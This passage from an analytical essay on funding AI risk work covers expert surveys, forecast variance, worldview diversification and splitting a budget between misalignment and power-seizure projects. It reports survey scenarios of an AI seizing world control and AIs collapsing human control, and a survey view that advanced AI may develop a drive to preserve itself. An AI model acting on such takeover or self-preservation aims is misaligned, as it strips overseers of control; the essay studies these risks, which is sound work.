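The two are compatible because the danger doesn't require AGI. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Today's AI could already be involved in any of these. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has an even chance of happening by 2035. That implies a probability of about 31% by then, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039.

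The two figures also imply a minimum level of risk without AGI. Even if a harm event were certain in every future with AGI by 2050, those futures would contribute only 0.40 of the 0.62. The remaining 0.22 must come from futures without AGI by 2050, which have a total probability of 0.60, so the chance of a harm event in those futures must be at least 37%. Someone who funds work on infrastructure failures can therefore ignore most of the argument about AGI dates.

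The 40% is only approximate because it is the product of two medians, which can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the probability that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The medians are 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40. But the experts' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 0.30, 0.16 and 0.45, with a median of 0.30. Multiplying the medians would give the right answer if the people most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, but we can't tell from the published medians whether they do.

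The ordering can also change. A fund impressed by METR's results might now give AGI by 2050 a probability of 70%, above the panel's 62% for a harm event. It should then probably raise the 62% too, since AGI would create new ways for harm to occur.

### Which danger

For disagreement between risk models, the most detailed figures are from August 2020. Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and to divide the probability among these scenarios:

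- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, which people have accidentally trained to seek influence, bring about a collapse of human control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between humans far worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Something else happens.

The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" had the highest median, at 20%. Individual researchers spread their probabilities much less evenly. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. For the single hostile AI, a quarter of the researchers gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating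 of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die).

The first three scenarios involve AI with the wrong goals, as Project A's risk model does. Their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%, but the median of the researchers' totals for the three was 50%. The 50% is the figure to use here, because adding medians is as unreliable as multiplying them.

The fund can't copy even that number into its table, because its own credences are conditional only on transformative AI arriving, not on it causing a catastrophe. If the chance of an existential catastrophe given transformative AI were 10%, the 50% would become 5%. This conversion doesn't change the ratios between scenarios, so those can be compared. The researchers thought wrong-goal scenarios were four or five times as likely as deliberate misuse, and the fund thinks A's model is three times as likely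 as C's. The comparison is rough because misuse is a broader category than the seizure of power in C's model.

Maxime Riche, a reader of the survey, tried to infer the relative importance of whole research fields from its results. By this estimate, work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents were so unsure and the scenarios overlap. Research fields also don't correspond to scenarios one to one. For example, some kinds of better cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

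The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed. By then, 69% had already lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since their first year in the field, perhaps because they now expected something else to happen first. The 20% for "something else" may be the most useful result today. Most of the respondents' other scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up, which supports the fund's decision to put a large share of its credence on "neither model is right".

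### Pace or consequences

People who reach different conclusions about AI may disagree about how fast it will improve or about what will happen when it does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each contributes to disagreement about the economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists assigned a 39% probability to slow AI progress by 2030, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress.

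Two economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its consequences. Suppose both expect growth of 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. They disagree only about pace, and their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 50% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 4% growth with it and the other 10%. They disagree only about consequences, and their forecasts are 3% and 6%.

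Karger and colleagues separated the two in real forecasts as follows:

1. Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), both overall and supposing rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of three.
2. They worked out what each economist must expect without rapid progress. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall and 4% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, must expect about 2.1% otherwise. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers to each question were inconsistent at this step, and the researchers left them out.
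3. They pooled everyone's distributions and calculated the total variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are.
4. They split the variance into a part within scenarios and a part between them.
5. They split each part again, into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the disagreement between forecasters.

Step 4 uses a standard identity, the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

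Here Y is the outcome, such as growth, S is the scenario, and E means the average. The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread of the scenarios' own averages. These are the results for economists:

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
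| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. For growth in 2030, different views of what happens within a scenario account for 16.1% of the variance, and different views of which scenario will occur account for 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters agree on the economics but disagree about the AI.

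The true contrast is probably less extreme than 50 to 1. Step 2 treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it counts disagreement between those two paces as disagreement within a scenario. This disagreement was large, with a quarter of economists giving slow progress 17% or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more. People may also have imagined different AI systems under the same label. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because people's written explanations departed from the scenarios in similar ways.

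The method also captures disagreement about the pace of AI progress only to the extent that pace changes the outcome. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.5% overall, a difference so small that even strong disagreement about pace could hardly affect the growth forecasts.

That is the main reason not to apply the result directly to catastrophic risk, which the researchers did not ask people to forecast. In Wave 9, the chance of catastrophe was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow, so disagreement about pace could explain much more of the disagreement about catastrophe. The result does support the more modest conclusion that colleagues who agree on a date for transformative AI may disagree about what follows, so a fund that spends a year settling the date may be no closer to choosing between Projects A and C.

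### Two views of what AI is

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. Of the 111 respondents, about two-thirds were academics and 9% safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

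Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

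The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. A much longer debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, in a separate adversarial collaboration, also changed few minds. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

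The clusters matter when combining survey figures. Respondents who thought AGI too far away to worry about also tended to hold the other sceptical beliefs, so opinions about the broad premise and the risk models are correlated. Suppose half of a group assigns a probability of 0.8 to the premise and 0.4 to a risk model if the premise is true, while the other half assigns 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the group's averages, 0.5 and 0.25, gives 0.125, but averaging each person's own product gives 0.17. A fund that consults several advisers should ask each for an estimate at every level, multiply each adviser's estimates together, and only then average across advisers.

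### How the wording changes the answer

In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. Experts' answers for rapid progress averaged 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who gives a 51% chance to unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance to almost none could reasonably answer 51, the average share of votes they expect, or 100, the share they think most likely. Someone else who is sure that progress will be ambiguous and split the panel about evenly could also answer 51. A co-author of the report replied that asking about a future vote lets the institute reward people for accuracy. In December 2025 the institute nevertheless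 changed the report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panellists. The Wave 8 question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

The critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher. The author answered that people could also choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower. Wave 9's slow scenario is similar, so its 2% chance of catastrophe isn't an estimate for a world in which AI stalls. The fund therefore shouldn't use it for the row of its table where the broad premise is false.

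Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey, the institute asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for odds of "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and the median was 1 in 15 million. The fivefold gap between Wave 9's 2% and 10% is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures, because the panel gave both in the same format.

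## Deciding how much should go to AI work at all

In 2018, about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to reducing risks from AI, according to Garfinkel. The organisation has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, so its $351 million for AI was roughly a third. Greater confidence in the broad premise can justify an increase like this, but the size of the increase also depends on how much present work can change the outcome and how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

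### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel's talk reconstructed what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument, which has three premises:

1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter more than effects on today's world alone.
2. Technology will probably make the future very different from the present.
3. AI is likely to cause especially large changes.

People who accept these premises often conclude that working on AI is a very good way to influence the long-run future. Garfinkel found the premises convincing but denied that the conclusion follows. The premises concern importance, while the conclusion concerns **leverage**, or how much an extra unit of work changes the outcome.

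Electricity, the steam engine and the wheel all changed the world enormously, but it is hard to think of anything people could have done early in the development of these technologies to improve the long-run results. Garfinkel's main example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people living today. It isn't clear that he could have done much. He would have needed to find something that could go either way, that would stay settled for centuries, and whose good or bad effects he could foresee.

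Garfinkel considered three more specific reasons for working on AI, and had doubts about each. One is instability, since competition over AI could make war between great powers more likely, for example if the technology favours attack over defence. But hardly anyone had researched this, and even a mid-sized war might not change the distant future. Another is "lock-in", where early decisions about AI persist for a very long time, as the design of the US Constitution has. Apart from the major religions, Garfinkel could find few examples that had lasted for hundreds of years, and he thought people could rarely have predicted which choices would turn out well.

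The third reason is accidents, in which a very capable system pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend. Garfinkel complained that the published arguments relied on toy scenarios, such as an AI that suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else and turns the world's resources into paperclips. In machine learning, developers usually start with a goal or source of feedback, and the system gradually becomes capable. Such systems can also learn behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so it wasn't obvious why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

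An audience member objected that AI, unlike a steam engine, solves problems by itself. Garfinkel partly agreed. People might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, and that would be the kind of lasting change that leverage requires. But if the handover took a thousand years, nobody alive today could do much to shape it. The objection therefore depends on how soon the handover might happen, and it has become stronger since 2018 because many experts now expect AGI within decades. It still leaves open what anyone should do before the handover.

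Despite these doubts, Garfinkel favoured AI work. No other cause had a decisive argument either, and he thought AI safety and governance were well ahead of most alternatives because they offered a plausible way to help. He conceded that some other causes have a clearer minimum value. Nuclear war has nearly happened, for instance, and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that civilisation would recover from one. He couldn't give a similar lower bound for AI, but thought it was possibly still the most promising area because so few people worked on it. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on technical safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind.

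That last reason has weakened most. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work. A funder can't justify an extra dollar today by citing how few people worked on the problem in 2018. Garfinkel also warned about "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI stays constant while their reasons for it change. His own main concern had moved from accidents to instability. Such a change can be sensible, but it is a good time for a funder to recalculate its AI budget.

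### From a credence to a budget

**Worldview diversification** means giving substantial resources to work based on each of several sets of basic assumptions that a funder finds plausible. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defended it partly by appeal to **diminishing returns**, where each additional dollar spent in an area achieves less than the one before. His rough intuition was that, in areas such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year would accomplish only about twice as much by giving ten times as much.

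To turn this into a rule, suppose that spending *x* on an area achieves *w* × *x*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The weight *w* is the funder's credence that the area's assumptions are true, multiplied by how much good the spending does if they are. In the best split, the last dollar achieves the same amount in every area, because otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar. The last dollar in an area achieves *a* × *w* × *x*^(*a* − 1). Setting this equal across areas gives:

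spending on an area ∝ *w*^(1/(1 − *a*))

*pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a reason to expect returns of this shape. Suppose all projects cost the same, and the number of projects at least *t* times as good as some baseline falls as a power of *t*, so a few are superb and many are mediocre. If a funder pays for the best projects first, the value of the next project then falls as a power of the total spent. Open Philanthropy assumed returns of this kind in a spreadsheet for comparing causes, with separate curves for improving health and raising incomes in poor countries.

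In Karnofsky's figures, ten times the money does twice the good, so 10^*a* = 2, *a* is about 0.30, and the exponent in the rule, 1/(1 − *a*), is about 1.43. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a funder has 10 units of money, and the first unit does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one. Open Philanthropy's footnotes to the post compare putting everything on the best worldview with splitting the money evenly. The last row below adds the best possible split.

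| How the funder splits the money | Money for the best worldview | Good done |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the best worldview | 10 | 10 |
| Evenly across all ten | 1 | 14 |
| In proportion to *w*^1.43 | 5.3 | 15.7 |

An even split does better than giving everything to one worldview, but a funder who thinks one worldview is five times as good as each of the others should still give it more than half of the money. Raising 5 to the power 1.43 gives 10, so that worldview should get ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the total.

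Suppose the best worldview is the one that favours AI work, and the funder halves its credence in the broad premise. This halves the weight on AI. Since 0.5^1.43 is about 0.37, the ratio of AI spending to spending on any other area falls to about 37% of what it was. AI's share of the whole budget falls less steeply, from 53% to 29%, because the money cut from AI work is divided among the other areas.

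The ratio falls by more than half because the exponent is greater than 1. How much more depends on *a*:

| *a* | Good done by ten times the money | Share for a worldview five times as good as nine others | AI's ratio to another area after its credence halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times as much | 40% | 46% of what it was |
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | 53% | 37% of what it was |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 74% | 25% of what it was |
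| 0.7 | 5 times as much | 96% | 10% of what it was |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times as much | nearly 100% | 0.1% of what it was |

A funder can therefore spend months refining its credence and still get the split badly wrong because its value for *a* was a guess. Karnofsky offered the tenfold-for-twofold figure as an intuition, and a funder has few ways to measure it.

When returns diminish this fast, moderate mistakes in the weights only slightly reduce the good a funder does. If the best worldview is really five times as good but the funder thinks it is only two and a half times as good, the funder will give it 29% of the money instead of 53%. The total good done falls from 15.7 to 15.3, a loss of about 2.5%. Two funders could therefore have very different AI budgets and do almost the same amount of good, provided their weights differ by a factor of two rather than a hundred.

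The $10 million fund can use the same rule. Project B, the cyber-defence work, pays 10 whether or not the broad premise is true, so it can stand for everything the fund might support without betting on that premise. (Project C can wait until the fund divides its money among risk models.) Project A pays 100 with probability 0.3*p*, so its weight is 30*p* and B's is 10. With *a* at 0.30, these are the best splits:

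| Credence in the broad premise (*p*) | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.28 | $4.4 million | $5.6 million |
| 0.25 | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |

Without diminishing returns, the fund should give A all $10 million if *p* is above one third and nothing if *p* is below. A change in *p* from 0.35 to 0.32 would then move the whole amount. With diminishing returns, the same change moves only about $300,000, which is more reasonable because forecasts of AI often change by three percentage points.

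### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that returns diminish at the same rate in every area. Karnofsky thought this was false for at least one area, cash transfers to the world's poorest people, because a funder can give far more without much fall in what each dollar achieves. If cash transfers have constant returns, a funder should pay for AI work until the last dollar does no more good than a cash transfer would, and give the rest as cash. Halving the credence then cuts the AI budget to 37% of what it was, and all the money saved goes to cash transfers. If the funder's total budget doubled, it would have no reason to spend more on AI.

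The rule gives the best total for each area from all sources, so the fund should subtract what other donors already give. If the right total for an area is $6 million and other donors give $5 million, the fund should add only $1 million. This is how the calculation accounts for Garfinkel's point about neglect. A funder should therefore expect its own ideal AI budget to shrink if many new donors start funding AI work.

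The rule also treats the list of projects as fixed, but a large funder can add to it. Coefficient Giving says it has historically tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes, and sometimes across them. But many of its best grants went to organisations that hardly existed until its staff recruited a founder. Staff who spend a year recruiting founders improve the returns in their own area, so a funder could underrate AI work because nobody has yet looked for founders in it. Work on a cause also has a minimum useful scale. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who know enough to give informed feedback. The rule never gives an area zero, but a very small allocation may not pay for even that one person.

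### When the stakes seem enormous

Some people think these refinements hardly matter, because so much depends on the long-run future. Karnofsky describes the view that it is best to focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so are more than 99% likely to be misguided. If one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as the others, a 1% chance that it is right still makes it 100 times as good in expectation. With *a* at 0.30, it should get about 730 times as much money as each of the others, which would be 99% of the budget if there were nine others.

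A high chance that the money will achieve nothing doesn't settle how much a funder should give to AI work. Investors diversify partly because losing everything would ruin them, but a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers no comparable penalty, so Karnofsky thought funders should mostly accept such risks. He also conceded that diminishing returns probably can't justify diversifying if one worldview really is orders of magnitude better than the others, and the dispute is about whether anyone has good grounds for believing that one is.

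One reason for doubt is that enormous ratios are easy to produce. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each of those hens has two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and no good if hens' suffering doesn't matter at all. A funder who accepts every argument of this kind will have to choose between funding work on hens and work on the far future by comparing two multipliers that nobody can check.

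Karnofsky replied to the extreme-stakes argument by citing a different kind of uncertainty, which he found hard to model and related to "cluster thinking". Cluster thinking means weighing several lines of reasoning and limiting how much any one of them can influence the decision, especially if it depends on a fragile estimate. On balance, he regarded the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value. This is more a judgement than an argument, and someone who trusts the large numbers need not share it.

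Open Philanthropy's footnotes contain a more precise version. Suppose the estimates for the ten worldviews contain mistakes, and one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 while another is worth nothing. An even split now achieves at least 1,008, while putting everything on the apparent best achieves about 208 on average, so diversifying looks nearly five times as good.

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. The worldview that looks best has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and an 80% chance of being worth 5, so its expected weight is 104. Each of the others has the same 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and an 80% chance of being worth 1, for an expected weight of 100.8. The five-to-one advantage shrinks to about 3%, so the worldview that looks best should get roughly a tenth of the money.

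The result depends on the assumption that any of the ten worldviews could be the one worth 1,000. If only the AI worldview had that chance, the same arithmetic would give it 99% of the budget. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI is unusual in how much it could be worth, and less about how to handle uncertainty. Spreading money widely makes sense for someone who thinks global health or scientific research could also have very large long-run effects, through routes nobody has noticed, but not for someone who thinks only AI could determine the whole future.

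Garfinkel's objection applies here as well, because the figure of 10,000 has to measure what a dollar achieves. Suppose the outcome of AI matters 10,000 times as much as the outcome of a health programme, but a dollar is only a thousandth as likely to change it. A dollar spent on AI then does 10 times as much good as a dollar spent on the health programme, and a 10% credence in the worldview reduces that ratio to 1. People who argue from the stakes usually have much better evidence for the importance of the outcome than for their ability to change it.

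### Values without a common scale

All of this assumes that a funder can measure different kinds of good in the same unit. *Worldview Diversification*, which sets out Coefficient Giving's current policy, gives doubt about that assumption as the most compelling reason to diversify. Some people measure good by adding up the welfare of all creatures that can feel, over millions of years if necessary, while others care most about obligations between people alive today. Coefficient Giving doubts that what these views value can be measured in the same unit, such as the value of saving one human life, though it admits that this position is controversial in philosophy.

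Its four worldviews differ in their evidence and methods as well as their values:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing** favours measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- **Global Catastrophic Risk** concentrates on unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit what humanity achieves.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** looks for improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other.
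- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to animals.

Coefficient Giving generally divides money between worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall. It says it has no precise formula, and accepts that this approach will not maximise good by any single standard. It might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview was overwhelmingly better.

Karnofsky's 2016 post offers another argument that needs no common scale. It adapts the "veil of ignorance", a device associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people agree on rules before they know their own position. For example, ten people have different values, and one of them will turn out to have 10 units of money while the others have none. If the rich person spends everything on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the other nine get nothing. If the rich person shares equally, every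 cause gets 1. Before anyone knows who will be rich, each person can expect 0.2 units for their own cause under the selfish rule and 1 under the sharing rule. They would all agree to share, even though the rich person's cause then gets half as much good as it would have under the selfish rule.

The veil of ignorance argument is about fairness between values, and it has little bearing on disagreements about facts. If two people both care most about preventing catastrophes, but one gives the broad premise a credence of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.25, they have no need to bargain. They can look for evidence or use a credence in between. The argument may be a good reason for a funder to support animal welfare alongside AI safety, but it doesn't justify treating a credence of 0.25 as if it were 0.5.

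Dividing money by worldview also changes which areas gain when credence in the broad premise falls. Suppose Global Catastrophic Risk had a fixed budget, with three-quarters for AI and a quarter for preventing pandemics. If the credence halved, the rule would reduce AI's share to 53%, and all the money AI lost would go to pandemic work. The budgets for global health and animals wouldn't change. If the funder instead compared every area on one scale, pandemic work, global health and animals would each get some of that money.

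*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) points out that fixed budgets miss gains from trade when opportunities vary from year to year. Suppose that this year an extra $1 million would achieve 10 units for animals, while the least useful $1 million in the health budget achieves 4 units for health, and that next year the position is reversed. If the health budget lends $1 million to the animal budget this year and gets it back next year, each side gains 10 units and loses 4. Both do better by their own standards, and nobody has to decide how to weigh animals against people. One remedy Sempere considers is to keep separate budgets but let them trade.

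### What the largest funder now spends

Coefficient Giving's budgets are not fixed. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, expecting this to make the last dollar each organisation spent roughly equally valuable (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Seven months later it raised the figure nearly sixfold, describing the increase as a one-off surge (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). By the end of November it had committed another $3.5 billion for the next two years.

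Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In a March 2026 letter, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff could have more effect by helping to start organisations that would grow later. By September its AI total was on course to almost triple, including $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far. Its biosecurity grants had also risen, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by that point in 2026.

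Greater confidence in the broad premise explains part of this. The chief executive wrote in the March letter that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but that people who expected AGI soon had made much better predictions than he had. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent trends in this way can also drive bubbles. Cari Tuna, who funds much of this work through Good Ventures with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, described a similar change to Stanford PACS in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For years she cared most about global health, and AI became urgent to her only as she watched the evidence of progress accumulate, though global health feels no less urgent to her now.

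Those two feelings are compatible, because a higher credence in the broad premise raises the weight on AI without changing the weight on malaria. The total budget isn't fixed, so more money for AI doesn't have to mean less for global health. Good Ventures' available assets grew by about half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, and its founders want to spend them faster. We therefore can't infer from the sixfold rise in AI commitments since 2024 how much the funder's credence has changed. Coefficient Giving also believes that most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off, so a later expected date might reduce the AI budget less than the simple rule implies.

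None of this gives a small donor much reason to diversify. Karnofsky thought diversifying made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, and Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. If an area already receives $100 million, another $100,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by about 0.07% when *a* is 0.30, so the best area for the donor's first dollar is almost certainly the best for the last. Suppose the large funders have already divided their money so that, by their own estimates, the last dollar does equal good in every area. A donor who shares their other views but has a higher credence in the broad premise should then give everything to AI work, while one with a lower credence should give it nothing.

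## Dividing AI work among risk models

If the $10 million fund had two trustees, with credences of 0.4 and 0.8 in the broad premise, they would want to spend different amounts on AI work. But their different credences would give them no reason to disagree about how to divide that money between Project A, on misaligned AI taking control, and Project C, on small groups seizing power. Neither project achieves anything if the premise is false, so halving the credence halves the expected value of both.

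### Why the broad premise cancels

With **logarithmic returns**, each doubling of spending on a project does the same amount of good. The good done by the last dollar is then proportional to the project's weight (its payoff multiplied by the credence that it pays) divided by the total spent on it. The power-law rule for dividing a budget approaches this case as *a* approaches 0. If the fund spends *x* on A and *z* on C, the last dollar does equal good in both when:

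0.3*p* × 100 / *x* = 0.1*p* × 100 / *z*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives *x* = 3*z*, so A should get three times as much as C whenever *p* is above zero.

Project A has a weight of 30*p*, Project B, the cyber-defence work, has a weight of 10 whatever *p* is, and Project C has a weight of 10*p*. Each project's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total weight.

| Credence in the broad premise (*p*) | Project A | Project B | Project C | Ratio of A to C |
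|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46% | 38% | 15% | 3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 57% | 24% | 19% | 3 to 1 |

The trustees therefore disagree only about B. Once they settle on a total for A and C together, they should all divide it in the same ratio. This is true for any pattern of diminishing returns, though the ratio depends on the pattern. With the power-law rule and *a* at 0.30, A gets 4.8 times as much as C at every value of *p*.

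The split between A and C depends on the conditional credences and the payoffs. A trustee who expects a human dictatorship to end eventually, but an AI takeover to be permanent, might cut C's payoff to 50 and want a ratio of 6 to 1. A trustee who instead raises the conditional credence in C's model from 0.1 to 0.2 would want 1.5 to 1. Both changes to the ratio are large, and revising *p* would not produce either of them.

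### When it doesn't cancel

The result fails if a project is also useful without transformative AI. In an earlier example, the chance that a small group uses AI to seize a country was 0.1 with transformative AI and 0.02 without it. If Project C helps in both cases, its weight is 100 × (0.1*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The ratio of A to C is then 2.9 to 1 when *p* is 0.8, 2.3 to 1 when it is 0.4, and only 1.1 to 1 when it is 0.1. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely therefore has more reason to favour C than someone who is confident of it.

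It also fails if evidence about *p* bears on the dangers too. Suppose the fund gives A's model a probability of 0.4 if transformative AI arrives within ten years and 0.2 if it arrives later, but gives C's model 0.1 in both cases. If the chance of arrival is 0.2 in each period, *p* is 0.4 and the ratio is 3 to 1. If rapid progress raises the chance of early arrival to 0.6, *p* doubles to 0.8, but the ratio rises only to 3.5 to 1.

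Work to reduce one risk may also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques, and their foreseeable improvements, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, an AI that reliably does what its operators want is more useful to operators planning a coup.

If success in Project A does 20 units of harm when C's model is right, A's expected payoff falls from 30*p* to 28*p*, and the ratio falls from 3 to 2.8. A would become worthless if the harm reached 300 units, or 33 units for a fund with the two credences reversed. The trade-off therefore matters most to people who worry more about human misuse than about misaligned AI.

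Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also conclude that alignment methods that don't increase misuse risk are possible in principle. A fund could look for these before cutting its alignment budget. They think preventing misuse of aligned AI depends especially on good governance, robust systems and "control" methods, which limit the damage an AI can do even if it has the wrong goals.

### What other people already spend

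So far the fund has acted as if nobody else were spending anything. Now suppose others already spend $30 million a year on A's problem, $5 million on B's and $1 million on C's. With the fund's $10 million, the total is $46 million. When *p* is 0.4, the best division of that total is $21.2 million for A, $17.7 million for B and $7.1 million for C.

A already has more than its ideal total, and the fund can't take money away from it. It should therefore give A nothing and look only at the $16 million available for B and C, which is its own $10 million plus the $6 million that others spend. Dividing that in the ratio of their weights, 10 to 4, gives B $11.4 million and C $4.6 million. After subtracting what others spend, these are the fund's best grants:

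| Credence in the broad premise (*p*) | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $0 | $6.4 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.8 | $0 | $3.9 million | $6.1 million |
| 1 | $0 | $3.0 million | $7.0 million |

Although the fund thinks A's risk model is three times as likely as C's, it should give A nothing, even if it is certain of the broad premise. When *p* is 0.4, the fund's conditional credence in A's model would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.66 before it should give A any money.

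This calculation depends on an accurate estimate of what others spend, which is hard to make because the fund has to decide which of that work counts. If the fund thinks little of the existing alignment research is useful, it has a reason to fund better alignment research. For example, if it thinks only a third of the $30 million is useful, A effectively has $10 million, and the best grants are $2 million for A, $5 million for B and $3 million for C.

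Dickens, who reviewed AI projects for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that cost-effectiveness may scale with the inverse of the money invested, as logarithmic returns imply. Dickens applies this to animals, supposing an 80% chance that AI aligned with human values will be good for them and a 20% chance that it will be bad. If work on that problem gets 5% as much money as AI safety, its last dollar does 0.2/0.05 = 4 times as much good as the last dollar spent on AI safety. This assumes that a bad outcome for animals would matter as much as the catastrophe that AI safety work aims to prevent, an assumption many funders would reject.

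Dickens also favours policy advocacy over research, citing an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. The review doesn't seriously try to measure the money going to each, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Dickens also believes that AI companies' policy spending goes mostly to opposing safety rules, which the formula doesn't account for. Adding that money to other spending on advocacy would make the area look well funded, even though most of the companies' share is spent against safety rules.

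### Futures in which few others will help

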